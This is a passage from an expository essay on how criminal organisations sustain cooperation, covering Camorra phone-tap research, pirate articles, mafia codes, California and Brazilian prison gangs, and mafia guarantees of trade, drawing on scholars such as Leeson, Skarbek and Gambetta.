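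The best evidence from real criminals comes from *Cooperation in criminal organizations* (Campana and Varese, 2013), a study of two groups whose phones the Italian police had tapped. One was a Camorra clan based near Naples, with branches in Scotland and the Netherlands. The other was a Russian group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. The Camorra data covered 51 members and about 1,400 contacts, and the Russian data covered 22 members and 295 contacts.

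Campana and Varese used the transcripts to record who spoke to whom, how often, and about which kind of work: running the group, acquiring resources, providing protection or investing money. They also recorded which pairs had shared information about violent acts. They measured kinship by blood ties to the boss in the Camorra clan and to any other member in the Russian group. They then tested whether kinship and shared information about violence predicted how often two men were in contact.

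The 51 men form 1,275 possible pairs, but each man appears in 50 of them, so one talkative member can affect many pairs at once. Ordinary regression would therefore overstate how certain the result is. Campana and Varese instead used the multivariate quadratic assignment procedure, which repeatedly shuffles the men's identities while leaving the structure of the network intact. If an association as strong as the real one rarely appears in the shuffled data, chance is unlikely to explain it.

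Kinship and shared information about violence both predicted contact, but shared information was the stronger predictor, even in the Camorra clan. The result also held for work that required no violence, such as acquiring clean bank accounts. According to the article, as quoted by Farrell in Washington Monthly, when the Camorra boss ordered a murder, every man in the firing squad had to fire at least one shot, so that each became a hostage to the others.

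Still, phone contact is a doubtful measure of cooperation. Criminals call each other to argue about debts as well as to work together, and a man who calls often may be checking on a partner he distrusts. The measure may also understate the importance of kinship, since brothers who see each other every week have less need to phone. It is therefore risky to conclude from phone contact that shared guilt binds criminals more tightly than kinship.

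The direction of causation is also unclear. Men who speak often have more chances to mention a murder, and most people would discuss one only with someone they already trusted. A senior member would probably hear about the violence and take part in many other calls because of his position. The finding about non-violent work shows that these pairs were not just planning attacks together, but it doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

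### Compromising information in the laboratory

An experiment can address the problem of causation because the researchers control when a player's secret can hurt him. Gambetta and Przepiorka had 186 students at the University of Bologna play a game for money with a new partner in every round. Each player could join a venture or stay out. If either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss decided who held the proceeds. The holder could share, so that each got €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the partner with a loss of €1. A player who expected every holder to take the €8.50 would stay out, because joining would earn him only €3.75 on average.

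After eight rounds, the experimenters labeled the 94 students who had chosen to run off at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". In later rounds, some students could pay €0.50 to impose a €4 penalty on a partner whose hawk label was visible. Running off gained a holder €2, so the penalty would deter a selfish hawk if running off made it more than 50 percentage points more likely. A purely selfish partner would never pay to punish someone he would not meet again, so the threat depended on spite or a sense of fairness.

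When the computer revealed everyone's label, hawks cooperated with each other more if the penalty was available, though still less than doves did. When players could choose whether to reveal their labels, pairs of hawks who both did so under threat of the penalty cooperated about as much as pairs of doves. But only a small minority of hawks did this, and they may have been unusually willing to cooperate or unusually quick to understand the game. The first result is better evidence that the penalty itself changed behaviour, because the hawks had no choice about revealing their labels.

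Gambetta and Przepiorka expected hawks to reveal themselves more often once the penalty made it useful, but hawks did so less often. Most hid their record even though partners assumed that anyone who did so was a hawk. Experienced criminals might do better than students, but they face the same difficulty in getting started because nobody wants to confess first.

Compromising information is also harder to give back than a prisoner. A man who returns a photograph may have kept a copy, so his partner remains exposed after their business is over. The same information can give a partner a reason to betray the others if the police arrest him and offer leniency for incriminating them. Each man in the Camorra boss's firing squad could then trade his evidence about the others for a shorter sentence.

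## Setting the rules in pirate crews and mafias

Hostages give a partner a reason not to cheat, but partners can still disagree about what counts as cheating. Suppose a member of a gang of robbers keeps a watch he found in a victim's coat. If the gang never decided whether small finds belong to the finder, some will call him a thief and others will defend him, and anyone who tries to punish him may end up fighting his friends. If they agreed beforehand to put everything into a common pile, each man knows the others will also consider the watch stolen. Rules can also limit a leader, who often holds the money and so has the best chance to cheat everyone else.

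English-speaking pirates wrote down rules of this kind, which they called articles. The best-known sets date from about 1716 to 1726. The economist Leeson (2007), in *An-arrgh-chy*, argued that articles and elected officers let pirates live together about as peacefully as people who had a government. Historians have disputed much of this.

### Captains and quartermasters

Pirate crews averaged about 80 men, based on figures from 37 ships, while a 200-ton merchant ship carried 13 to 17. Blackbeard had 300 men on one ship, and Bartholomew Roberts at one point commanded four ships and 508 men.

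Most pirates came from merchant ships, where the captain controlled the food, the pay and the punishments. According to Leeson, captains had this power because the owners stayed ashore and needed someone aboard to stop the sailors from stealing the cargo. But a captain with that much power could also starve and underpay his men. Pirates stole their ships, so they had no owner to satisfy and could choose a captain who suited them.

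Pirate crews needed a captain because they couldn't hold a vote in the middle of a battle. He had absolute command when the crew was chasing a ship or fighting. At other times, much of the power belonged to the quartermaster, whom the crew also elected. The quartermaster handed out food, divided the plunder, settled quarrels and punished minor offences. A captain who wanted to cheat the crew would usually have needed the quartermaster's help, but the two were often rivals because crews sometimes promoted a good quartermaster to replace a bad captain.

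Crews did remove captains. Charles Vane's men voted him out for cowardice. Leeson, in *The Invisible Hook*, adds Benjamin Hornigold, removed for refusing to attack English ships, and Edward England, removed for breaking his crew's rule that they should kill anyone who resisted. Christopher Moody's crew put him and twelve supporters into an open boat, and nobody heard from them again. Crews punished quartermasters too. In 1691, a crew marooned Samuel Burgess for cheating them over food.

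### The articles of Roberts's crew

The articles of Roberts's crew survive in *A General History of the Pyrates*, a 1720s book whose author called himself Captain Charles Johnson.

| Article | Rule | Penalty or payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every man votes on important matters and has an equal right to fresh food and strong drink, unless the crew votes for rationing | |
| 2 | Men board captured ships in turn, from a list, and may take a change of clothes | Marooning for defrauding the company of a dollar or more; slit ears and nose, then exile ashore, for robbing a shipmate |
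| 3 | No playing cards or dice for money | |
| 4 | Lights out at eight; anyone still drinking does it on the open deck | |
| 5 | Each man keeps his guns and cutlass clean and ready | |
| 6 | No boys or women aboard | Death for bringing a woman to sea in disguise |
| 7 | No deserting the ship or one's post in battle | Death or marooning |
| 8 | No fighting aboard; men settle quarrels ashore with sword and pistol | |
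| 9 | No talk of breaking up until each man has shared £1,000 | 800 dollars for a lost limb, and less for smaller injuries |
| 10 | Shares of plunder | Captain and quartermaster 2 each; master, boatswain and gunner 1½; other officers 1¼; everyone else 1 |
| 11 | Musicians may rest on the Sabbath but need special permission on other days | |

Article 2 of the pirate Bartholomew Roberts's code let a man keep a change of clothes from a captured ship, but silver belonged to the whole crew. Anyone who cheated the crew of a dollar's worth was marooned, which meant being left on a desolate coast with a gun, a few shot, a bottle of powder and a bottle of water.

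Articles 3, 4, 6 and 8 were mostly about preventing fights. Article 8 also set out how to settle quarrels among the 80 armed men. If the quartermaster could not reconcile the two men in a quarrel, he took them ashore and supervised a duel, first with pistols and then, if both missed, with cutlasses until one drew blood. When the crew could not agree on what an article meant, they appointed a jury to decide.

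Article 9 set the crew a target of £1,000 a man instead of an end date. As the first section explained, cooperation can break down when everyone knows which period will be the last. That danger was smaller here because nobody knew when the next rich ship would appear, but it would have grown as the crew neared the target.

The injury payments gave men a reason to take risks in a fight. The buccaneers of the previous century, raiders who often had a government's permission, used a more detailed scale. Alexander Exquemelin, a surgeon who sailed with them, recorded payments of 600 pieces of eight for the loss of a right arm, 500 for a left arm and 100 for an eye or a finger.

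### Dividing £9,000

In 1722, John Evans's crew of 30 took £9,000 in less than six months. An equal split would have given them £300 each. To see how Roberts's scale would have worked, suppose the 30 included a captain, a quartermaster, a master, a boatswain, a gunner and two other officers. The number of shares is then

(2 × 2) + (3 × 1½) + (2 × 1¼) + (23 × 1) = 34.

Dividing £9,000 into 34 shares makes each share about £265. The captain and quartermaster get £529 each, the next three officers £397, and the other two £331. A merchant seaman earned between £15 and £33 a year, so even the lowest-ranking pirate would have received at least eight years of a seaman's pay.

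If one man had lost a leg, the crew would first have set aside 800 dollars for him, or about £180 at 4s 6d to the dollar. This would have reduced a share to £259, costing each ordinary pirate about £5.

By the same arithmetic, an ordinary pirate who hid £100 from the common stock would have gained about £97, while each of the other ordinary men lost only £3. Few people would confront an armed thief alone over £3, but more might if they knew the whole crew would join in. A published rule and a fixed penalty made that more likely.

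### Why crews kept to the articles

Leeson emphasizes consent. Everyone swore to the articles before sailing, and a man who disliked them could look for another crew. This would have reduced later disputes and kept out some of the men likely to start them. But a pirate could still steal a jewel months after swearing the oath, so consent alone does not make the rules self-enforcing.

The balance of force aboard probably mattered more. The whole crew carried weapons, and a captain who ignored the articles had no owner or court to back him. Some crews made random searches for hidden loot, and Sam Bellamy's crew kept its money in unguarded chests so that the quartermaster could not secretly lock any of it away. Marooning also lowered the punishment profit, described in the first section, so far that even men who expected a short career had reason not to cheat.

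Voting also made it easier to remove a captain. Sailors on English and American merchant ships attempted fewer than 60 documented mutinies between 1700 and 1750, and only half succeeded. A sailor who rebelled and got no support could expect severe punishment. On a pirate ship, a vote let each man see how many others wanted the captain removed before anyone had to use force.

Privateers, private warships licensed by a government to attack enemy ships, used articles similar to those of pirates, even though they could rely on the courts. On the expedition that Woodes Rogers led from 1708 to 1711, a man who hid plunder worth more than one piece of eight lost his shares. Unlike pirate ships, privateers had owners ashore, and their crews could not vote the captain out. Leeson concludes that pirates wrote articles partly because they shared plunder, and elected captains because they had no absentee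 owners.

### What historians doubt

*Well-Behaved Pirates Seldom Make History* (Hanna 2015) gives a much darker account of the articles. Until about 1716, colonial ports often welcomed men who had robbed foreign ships, and many retired there quietly. Once those ports closed to them, captains struggled to find recruits and forced captured sailors to join. Some of these sailors signed the articles only to avoid cruel treatment, knowing that a colonial court would take the signature as proof of guilt. For them, the articles worked like the incriminating secrets in the previous section, because a man who had signed could no longer safely go home.

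Leeson had already argued in 2007 that many supposedly forced men had volunteered and asked the pirates to put on a show of force, so that they would have a defence if the navy caught them. He also accepted that some crews made captives sign the ship's articles, while others left them alone but gave them no vote until they signed. The number of men who were forced cannot be determined from trial records, because volunteers facing the gallows had a strong reason to claim they had been forced too.

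The evidence is also limited. In *Pirate Democracy*, a post on a pirate history forum, Fox (2007) counted only five complete sets of articles, three of them in the *General History*. According to another post in the discussion, Blackbeard appointed captains to the ships he captured without an election. Hanna says that the author of the *General History* wrote for prosperous readers and that the book's most famous speech, Bellamy's tirade against the rich, was invented. Leeson concedes that the book contains errors but says historians generally treat it as reliable on matters of fact.

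He also cites witnesses from outside the book. William Snelgrave, whom pirates captured and later released, described three captains who borrowed fine clothes from the plunder to impress women ashore without asking the quartermaster. Their crews were furious and said the captains would soon take whatever they liked. Snelgrave had little reason to flatter his captors, so his account is fairly good evidence that some crews restrained their captains.

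Another witness, the pirate Walter Kennedy, supports both sides. Leeson quotes him on how carefully pirates avoided giving one man too much power, while Hanna quotes him on how miserable they were, constantly afraid of capture and with almost nowhere safe to land.

In a later thesis, *'Piratical Schemes and Contracts'* (2013), Fox used the articles to argue that pirates were less equal and less democratic than their reputation suggests, and that they copied nearly all their practices from lawful society. If so, pirates invented few of these rules, though borrowed rules may work just as well.

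Pirate crews did not stay together long, which is a harder problem for Leeson. They handled serious disagreements by splitting up, and the history site Weapons and Warfare describes the result as "chronic instability". Leeson can reply that an unhappy minority was free to leave and draw up new articles, which was better than fighting aboard a ship full of gunpowder. But the articles then rarely had to hold an unhappy crew together for long, so they are evidence only that written rules can keep order among armed men for the length of a voyage.

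### What mafia codes contain

Unlike pirate crews, mafia families have lasted for generations, and their members do not live together. Catino (2015), in *Mafia rules*, studied the codes of the Sicilian and American Cosa Nostra and found a few written rules and several unwritten ones. The rules had three purposes: to help members work together, to settle conflicts and contain violence, and to keep secrets. The section on commissions covers rules on killings between families, which serve the second purpose.

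A new member begins by swearing an oath to be faithful to Cosa Nostra while, by most accounts, a holy card burns. He accepts that his own flesh should burn like the saint's picture if he betrays the organization. According to UPI (2007), police found a copy of this oath in the briefcase of Salvatore Lo Piccolo, a Palermo boss whom they arrested on 5 November 2007.

The briefcase also held a typed list of ten rules headed "Rights and Duties". Members must not befriend the police or spend time in bars, and they must keep their appointments. They may not introduce themselves directly to another member, which matches the American custom Pistone had to get around. Fox News' *Mafia 10 Commandments Found in Italy After Arrests* quotes a rule that members must be available at any moment, "even if your wife is about to give birth".

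Some rules that look like etiquette have a practical use. Members must not even look at their friends' wives, because a man who sleeps with another member's wife may start a feud that harms the family well beyond the two men. Members also must not take money belonging to other people or other families. This rule covers theft and probably many disputes over debts, though it is much vaguer than Roberts's one-dollar limit. Time noted that the list has no rule against killing.

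None of Lo Piccolo's ten rules limits the boss. They cover how members should behave but not how to divide the proceeds, whereas Roberts's men had a vote and knew exactly how much their captain could take. These omissions make sense if, as police believed, Lo Piccolo wrote the rules himself. The Independent interpreted the list as a warning to younger mafiosi who were too fond of *The Sopranos*.

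### Clear rules and evidence for the police

Writing a rule down makes it harder for a member to claim that he misunderstood it, or for a boss to change it when it suits him. But police can seize written rules and show them to a judge. Cosa Nostra therefore has a strong tradition of writing nothing down, as the crime writer Jones points out in *The Rules of the Game*.

Pirates had more reason than mafias to write their rules down. A captain might have to get dozens of strangers to agree within days, and a volunteer already faced hanging if the navy caught him, so signing added little to his risk. A mafia family can teach its rules by word of mouth over many years. Some prison gangs, whose members come and go, have written constitutions even though guards search their cells.

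The risk also depends on what is written down. A rule against visiting bars incriminates nobody in particular, although a copy of the oath may help show that its owner belongs to the mafia. Orders and names are much more dangerous. Bernardo Provenzano, the boss of bosses until his arrest in 2006, ran the organization through tiny typed notes called pizzini, which trusted men delivered by hand, according to Time. Lo Piccolo was trying to flush such notes down the toilet when police burst in, according to Zoomata's *Mafia 'Ten Commandments' Found*, but the rules were still among his papers.

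### How often mafiosi break their rules

Nobody can give a reliable rate of violations, because most leave no record unless they end in a murder or a trial. The rule of silence is the easiest to check. The 258 Cosa Nostra collaborators counted in the previous section had all broken it, and that number leaves out anyone who talked but had since died or left the programme. The count also doesn't measure how many others kept quiet when they had the same chance.

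Members probably break the lesser rules more often. UPI reported that Lo Piccolo was worried about the discipline of younger members, and a boss has little need to type out rules that everyone follows. The code also failed to contain the struggle over who would succeed Provenzano, which was under way when the list was written. That struggle brought more violence to Sicily, according to DNI Open Source Center's *Changes in Mafia Leadership Reveal New Links to US-Based La Cosa Nostra* (2007).

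Bosses also choose when to enforce the rules. Jones describes mafiosi applying them flexibly and sometimes ignoring them. A boss may forgive a good earner for an offense that would get another man killed, and members who notice this will pay more attention to the boss's moods than to the code.

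## How prison gangs make and enforce rules

California had prisons for more than a century before it had prison gangs. Now a man who enters a California prison has almost no choice but to join a racially segregated group under a powerful gang, the political economist David Skarbek said in Asterisk's *Why We Have Prison Gangs*. Prisoners had always needed some way to collect debts and stop fights, so that need alone cannot explain why the gangs appeared when they did.

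### From reputation to group responsibility

Before the gangs, California prisoners followed an unwritten "convict code" that forbade lying, stealing, complaining and informing, and required them to pay their debts. Nobody was in charge of the code. Prisoners who kept breaking it lost the friends who would otherwise have backed them up, which made them easier victims. Skarbek (2024), in *The political economy of criminal governance*, argues that the code worked because the prison population was small and ethnically similar, and that it began to fail in the late 1950s.

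The state held a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s and more than 170,000 in 2006, when its average prison held 5,200. Many men served their sentences in several prisons, and prisoners could not easily learn how a man had behaved in his previous prison. Violence and rioting surged in the 1960s, and prisoners formed the first gangs to protect themselves.

The threat of a bad reputation is less effective at making prisoners repay debts in a large prison with frequent transfers. Suppose a prisoner has bought $200 worth of heroin on credit, and would lose $1,000 over the rest of his sentence if other sellers heard he hadn't paid and refused him credit. He pays if the chance that they will hear is above 20%. On a wing where sixty men know each other, they almost certainly will. If he is one of 5,000 prisoners and may be transferred next month, the chance might be 10%. Defaulting then costs him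 only $100 on average, so he keeps the $200.

Under group responsibility, a whole group answers for the debts and offences of each member. A prisoner who sells on credit needs to know only which group the buyer belongs to, and if the buyer doesn't pay, the seller complains to that group's leader. The leader wants to prevent a fight, because officers respond to fights by locking down whole cellblocks, and his men can't sell drugs during a lockdown. If a lockdown would cost his gang $5,000 and ignoring the complaint has a 10% chance of causing one, ignoring it costs $500 on average, so the leader does better to pay a $200 debt.

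The leader can also make the buyer work off the debt, perhaps by attacking someone for the other gang, or have him beaten until the seller's gang is satisfied. If leaders always paid and did nothing more, members would have a reason to run up debts at the gang's expense. Skarbek quotes one leader as saying he "had to beat down my own guys" to avoid lockdowns and riots. He could do this because he knew his men personally, even though the seller did not know them.

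However, a quarrel between two men can become a fight between two groups, and prisoners who had nothing to do with a debt may have to join in or be punished for refusing.

Several gang practices make sense if gangs must answer for their members. They inspect new arrivals' court papers and attack sex offenders, whom no group wants to answer for. Membership is permanent and nobody can belong to two gangs, so it is always clear which gang answers for a man. Race lets strangers guess his group by sight. Gangs also want their rivals to recruit, which would make little sense if they were only enemies. One prisoner complained that the Black prisoners were slow to instruct their newcomers and said he had reminded them several times that they had a new man on the yard.

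### Taxing dealers who are still free

The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang whose members have mostly been Hispanic men from Southern California, also collects money from drug dealers outside prison. Skarbek cites estimates that it has about 300 full, or "made", members and roughly 1,000 associates. Los Angeles has an estimated 21,000 Hispanic street gang members, about 70 for every made member, and many of them are armed.

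Skarbek argued in *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011) that dealers pay prison gangs because they expect to go to jail. Los Angeles County covers more than 4,000 square miles but has only a few jails, so dealers from distant neighbourhoods end up in the same buildings. A new arrival is usually unarmed and has few allies, while the gang's members are organized and often armed. Other prisoners will also attack for the gang, out of fear or to gain status.

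Suppose the tax is $200 a week and a dealer has a 1% chance of going to jail in any week, which adds up to about 41% over a year. If H is the harm he avoids in jail by having paid, expressed in dollars, paying is worthwhile when

0.01 × H > 200,

so H must be more than $20,000. He may well value it that highly. A member of the Maravilla gangs of East Los Angeles, which refused to pay, described how four or five men broke his jaw and ribs when he arrived in jail.

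Judging by recidivism figures, a 1% weekly chance seems somewhat high, but not absurd. In Los Angeles in 2004, about 29% of people convicted of selling drugs were back in prison within a year of release. That matches a constant weekly chance of about 0.65%, which would raise the required harm to about $31,000. But many people who are arrested go to county jail without returning to state prison, so a dealer's weekly chance of being held where the gang can reach him is probably higher than 0.65%.

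If the gang also provides services that the dealer values, he will pay to avoid a smaller harm:

| Weekly chance of jail | Harm needed if the tax buys nothing else | Harm needed if it also buys services worth $100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $5,000 |

If a dealer becomes twice as likely to go to jail, the gang can make him pay by threatening half as much harm there. This is one reason to take seriously Lessing's argument in *A Hole at the Center of the State* that mass incarceration can strengthen prison gangs even if it reduces crime. The gang can also attack a dealer's friends or relatives who are already in jail, so even a dealer who expects to avoid arrest may pay.

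*The Mexican Mafia* (2011), a blog post about Skarbek's article, puts the gang's tax at 10–30% of revenue, while Skarbek's later essay says the gang typically asks for 25–30%. At the later rate, a dealer paying $200 a week would be taking in about $670 to $800.

### What the dealers get in return

The Mexican Mafia provides street gangs with four main services:

- It protects those who have paid from attack in jail.
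- It protects their drugs and territory. Affiliated gangs such as MS-13 put the number 13 in their names as a warning to robbers, and the Mexican Mafia has sent associates to kill people who stole from its affiliates.
- It settles disputes between gangs. In February 1994, its representatives met members of MS-13 and the 18th Street Gang after a member of one had killed a member of the other, according to Mises Daily.
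- It restricts violence that hurts the trade as a whole. In the 1990s, it banned drive-by shootings, which drew police attention to every gang in the area.

Skarbek used the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit" to explain why a gang that could simply take money also provides services. A robber passing through a village takes everything, but one who plans to stay takes only part, so that the villagers keep working, and protects them from other robbers because he will share in next year's harvest. Similarly, a gang that taxes most of the Hispanic dealers in Los Angeles loses revenue whenever they fight or rob each other. The ban on drive-by shootings works like Schelling's example of a monopoly that would stop hijackers from killing drivers.

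But much of this protection is from the Mexican Mafia itself, which is the usual mark of extortion. In *Criminal Extortion*, Skarbek described the same payments as extortion of free criminals by imprisoned ones. The Maravilla gangs refused to pay from 1993 to 2006 even though their members were constantly beaten and stabbed in jail, so they evidently didn't think the services were worth the price. Skarbek later thought that the gang does more than extort, and the two descriptions are compatible. Many dealers would probably stop paying if the threat disappeared, even if they benefit from fewer robberies and gang wars.

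The strongest evidence for his explanation is which criminals don't pay the tax. The Mexican Mafia does not tax black and white dealers, who have other gangs to protect them in jail. It also cannot tax Hispanic dealers in Santa Clara County, where its rival La Nuestra Familia controls the jails and collects the tax instead. Jewel thieves and embezzlers mostly escape the tax because, unlike dealers, they don't need to be easy for customers to find. These limits would be harder to explain if the Mexican Mafia's power came from its reputation alone.

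Skarbek's 2011 evidence came from federal indictments and other legal documents. These can show that the gang demanded taxes and settled disputes, but prosecutors write indictments to prove a conspiracy and have little reason to describe dealers who quietly paid nothing. The documents are therefore weak evidence of how many dealers pay or how often the gang keeps its side of the deal.

### The constitution of La Nuestra Familia

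A gang strong enough to punish a stranger who cheats its members is also strong enough to rob those members. Pirates who disliked their captain could vote him out or join another crew, but members of La Nuestra Familia, mostly Hispanic men from Northern California, cannot leave the prison. Under the gang's "blood in, blood out" rule, a recruit has to attack or kill an enemy to join and can leave the gang only by dying.

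The founders wrote a constitution in the 1960s that set up four ranks. A General commanded up to ten Captains, usually in different prisons, and each Captain commanded Lieutenants and Soldiers. According to the constitution, the General's powers "shall have no limit", but other articles limited them considerably:

| Problem | What the constitution provided |
|---|---|
| The General abuses his power | All the Captains together can impeach him by signing a statement; the highest-ranking Captain replaces him |
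| The General fills the ranks with friends | In peacetime he can dismiss a Captain, but that Captain's men elect the replacement |
| A Captain mistreats a Lieutenant | The Lieutenant can appeal to the General, who appoints at least three Soldiers to investigate |
| Someone tries to kill the General | The gang is at war at once, and the General can appoint Captains himself |

Leeson and Skarbek (2010) argue in *Criminal Constitutions* that a gang's constitution, like a pirate crew's articles, gives members shared rules and an agreed way to enforce them. They cite a study of 37 street gangs, 22 of which had written constitutions.

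La Nuestra Familia's procedures were seriously tested in 1978, when members found that the General was embezzling tens of thousands of dollars. He denied it and refused to hand over the financial records. The members impeached him, but he would not step down or return the money, so the gang tried to kill him. He survived, and the gang expelled him and kept him on its hit list.

Leeson and Skarbek see this as an example of rules helping members act together against a leader, which seems right but incomplete. The Captains had a share in the stolen money and an agreed procedure for dealing with the thief. But impeachment was supposed to remove a General peacefully, and it did not. The General had no reason to accept the verdict if he thought he could survive the attack, and the Captains could not use the constitution to get the money back.

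The rules also made it hard to remove a General who was less obviously guilty, because every Captain had to sign. If each of ten Captains had independently been 90% likely to sign, all ten would have done so only about 35% of the time. The first to sign also ran a risk, because the General could dismiss him before the others signed. A failed attempt to kill the General could even strengthen him, because the state of war that followed would let him choose his own Captains.

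Skarbek cites La Nuestra Familia's survival for more than sixty years as evidence that its constitution works well enough. But the gang has changed the constitution in important ways over that time, and its control of drug sales and threats against deserters could have held the gang together even without a constitution. Separating these explanations would require comparing La Nuestra Familia with similar gangs that had no constitution, including those that collapsed.

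### The records of Brazil's PCC

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a prison gang from São Paulo, enforces many of its rules with relatively little violence. It supplies drugs on credit, keeps detailed records of its loans, and punishes defaulters fairly lightly, as Skarbek notes.

Seized documents from upstate São Paulo show that in five months the PCC supplied 550 kg of crack and 90 kg of powder cocaine to about 500 independent dealers in 89 municipalities, giving them about $3.2 million in credit, or an average of $6,400 each. An estimated 14% to 27% of the credit went unpaid. If defaulters paid nothing, the PCC would have had to charge between 16% and 37% more to cover the loss. Those losses would be alarming for a legal bank, but a drug wholesaler with high margins may be able to afford them.

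The punishments in the documents were overwhelmingly nonviolent, and the PCC's record-keeping helps explain how it can manage with such mild ones. If a dealer's default is on file, he can't easily hide it by moving to another town, and people who regard the PCC's procedures as fair will look down on him. Records thus partly replace the gossip that made reputations known in a small prison. The PCC also spends part of its profits on members' families, so a member in good standing has that support to lose as well as his safety.

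These records are better evidence than interviews in one respect, because the PCC wrote them to run its business rather than to impress outsiders. They may still understate its violence. Clerks might not write down every beating, and even a dealer who receives a mild penalty knows that the PCC has carried out armed attacks that paralysed parts of Brazilian cities. The figures also cover only one region over a short period.

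Prison homicides in São Paulo fell substantially after the PCC consolidated its control in 2006. The gang stopped prisoners from carrying knives, and its courts began to hear their disputes. But it had defeated its rivals by then, so part of the fall may reflect the end of a war between gangs.

### The theory in other prisons

If Skarbek's theory is right, prisoners should govern themselves more where officials govern less. They should rely on individual reputations in small prisons and turn to gangs or other central bodies in large ones. Prisons in several countries mostly fit:

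| Prisons | Number of prisoners | Official provision | How prisoners keep order |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, men | Average of 5,200 per prison in 2006 | Officials leave much of the daily order to gangs | Gangs and group responsibility |
| California, women | About 5,400 in the whole state in 2015 | The same prison department | Reputation and small, informal "families" |
| England and Wales | Average of 710 per prison | Much closer official control than in Latin America | Individual reputation |
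| Norway | Average of 88 per prison | Almost as many staff as prisoners | Ostracism and sharing |
| San Pedro, Bolivia | About 1,500 | Guards at the gate and a little poor food | Elected delegates and committees |
| Kyrgyzstan | About 10,000, mostly in 11 prison colonies | 35% of what the prisons needed in 2016 | One hierarchy of professional criminals |

In one Norwegian prison, men who smuggled drugs out of the treatment programme shared them instead of selling them, so nobody had a drug debt to collect. At San Pedro, by contrast, prisoners bought and sold their cells using title deeds stamped by an elected delegate, and sellers ignored the guards' views on the sale.

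Size seems to matter less than the theory suggests. San Pedro is smaller than the largest English prison, and the Kyrgyz colonies average fewer than about 900 men each, yet both have central authorities that English prisons lack. Official neglect explains these two cases better than size does. England and Wales hold about 85,000 prisoners in total, so a large national prison population does not produce gangs if individual prisons stay fairly small.

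### Race, street gangs and official policy

Racial conflict does not seem to fully explain why California's prison gangs formed. The state's prisons became more diverse, but women's prisons are as diverse as men's, and the women did not form gangs. In 2011, two prisoners picked at random within either system had about a 70% chance of belonging to different ethnic groups. Gangs also don't divide exactly along racial lines. The Mexican Mafia and La Nuestra Familia are both Hispanic, and two of the white gangs are enemies. Race probably helped determine which groups formed, and group responsibility then gave prisoners a reason to keep the races apart.

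Some prison gangs begin as organizations outside prison. In Northern Ireland, the average daily prison population rose from 617 in 1969 to 2,517 in 1974 as the government locked up large numbers of people during the conflict. Republican and loyalist paramilitaries took control of the crowded prison compounds, but their organizations and their reasons for hating each other already existed outside. Skarbek's theory explains why gangs were able to take control, but not why these particular groups did.

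California's street gangs also supply many of the men who serve the prison gangs. But rival Southern Californian street gangs must stop fighting and work together once their members are in prison, which is hard to explain as a habit brought in from the street.

Prison officials have also influenced how prisoners divide into groups. One white prisoner said officers had told him he would associate only with white prisoners. *Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* models a warden who keeps several gangs in place so that none becomes too powerful. In the model, this limits smuggling but leaves the gangs able to settle disputes. The model may explain why California has several prison gangs while São Paulo has one dominant gang, but it does not establish that wardens reason this way.

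It is also unclear whether the gangs have made California's prisons safer. Skarbek acknowledges that violent men may be more likely to join gangs, and that gangs formed because prisons were already becoming more violent. *Counterproductive punishment* (Lessing 2017) adds that the most powerful prison gangs can organize mass violence outside prison to force concessions from the state. Prison violence figures don't include this violence.

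The dormitories for gay and transgender prisoners in the Los Angeles County jail have no gangs, although gangs have great power in the rest of the jail. This allows an unusually close comparison. Each dormitory holds about 100 people, many of whom know each other from earlier stays, and officials supervise them well. Because the dormitories differ from the rest of the jail in all of these ways, it is hard to say which difference keeps the gangs out.

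## Paying a mafia to enforce other people's deals

Prison gangs mostly settle debts among fellow inmates, but mafias also sell enforcement to people who belong to no gang. In *The Sicilian Mafia*, Gambetta (1993) argued that the Mafia is an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection, including protection against being cheated in a deal. Much of his evidence came from confessions that the judge Giovanni Falcone and his colleagues obtained from mafiosi in the 1980s.

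Sicilians long had little reason to trust the courts. Gambetta (2000) argued in *Mafia* that people who cannot rely on the law also become wary of each other, so buyers and sellers pass up trades that would benefit both. A man they both fear can charge a fee to make such a trade possible.

### A guaranteed horse sale

In 1863, a coachman in Naples complained that he had bought a terrible horse. It slipped on slopes, was afraid of bells and had just crashed into a flock of sheep. A member of the Camorra used to check the sales at the horse market and took a tip from both buyer and seller. The coachman called him "a great gentleman", but had to buy this horse without him because he was in jail.

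Suppose a sound horse is worth 100 to the coachman and a lame one 20 (the figures are invented). An honest seller won't part with a sound horse for less than 70. The coachman can't tell them apart and thinks half the horses for sale are lame, so he will pay at most 60. The honest seller keeps his horse, and soon only lame ones are for sale. With a guarantor, the sound horse can sell for 85. Buyer and seller each gain 15, so each can tip the guarantor 5 and still gain 10.

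The guarantor promises the buyer that the horse is sound. He promises the seller that the buyer will believe it and, if the sale is on credit, that the buyer will pay. If the horse is lame, the seller has to answer to the guarantor. The coachman did not explain how the guarantor kept sellers honest, but Gambetta presumes he relied on his reputation for toughness.

A seller who passes off a lame horse as sound for 85 gains 65. If the guarantor hears about half of all frauds, he has to threaten harm worth more than 130 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If he hears about only one in ten, the harm must be worth more than 650. He therefore needs grooms and stable boys to tell him about frauds, so that he can keep order with milder threats.

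He also needs people to believe his threats without frequent proof, since violence can lead to arrest or revenge. *Land Reform, the Market for Protection* (Bandiera 2002) recounts the case of an estate manager, interviewed by the anthropologist Anton Blok, who hired a mafioso as a guard when cattle theft was rampant. The thefts stopped, although the man rarely inspected the farm. He only had to let people know that he was watching over the estate.

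According to Gambetta, the guarantor vouches only for particular sales by a few sellers, whose tips also pay for steering customers away from their competitors. If he vouched for every seller and tried to collect from them all, some could benefit from the market's good name without paying him, and he could not check every horse. Buyers might also start to trust the sellers themselves, and then nobody would need him. A seller he leaves out gains little by offering better horses and needs to find a mafioso of his own or become one.

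### Impostors and refusals to pay

A man who has never hurt anyone can claim to be from the Mafia and ask a shopkeeper for money. In *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, Smith and Varese modelled what happens when shopkeepers cannot tell such "fakers" from real mafiosi.

In their model, a real mafioso punishes a shopkeeper who refuses to pay, but only when there are few police about. A faker generally does not punish anyone, because he fears both the police and the Mafia. If m is the chance that the visitor is a real mafioso, r the chance that policing is light enough for him to punish, D the damage he would do and E the sum he demands, the shopkeeper pays when

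m × r × D ≥ E.

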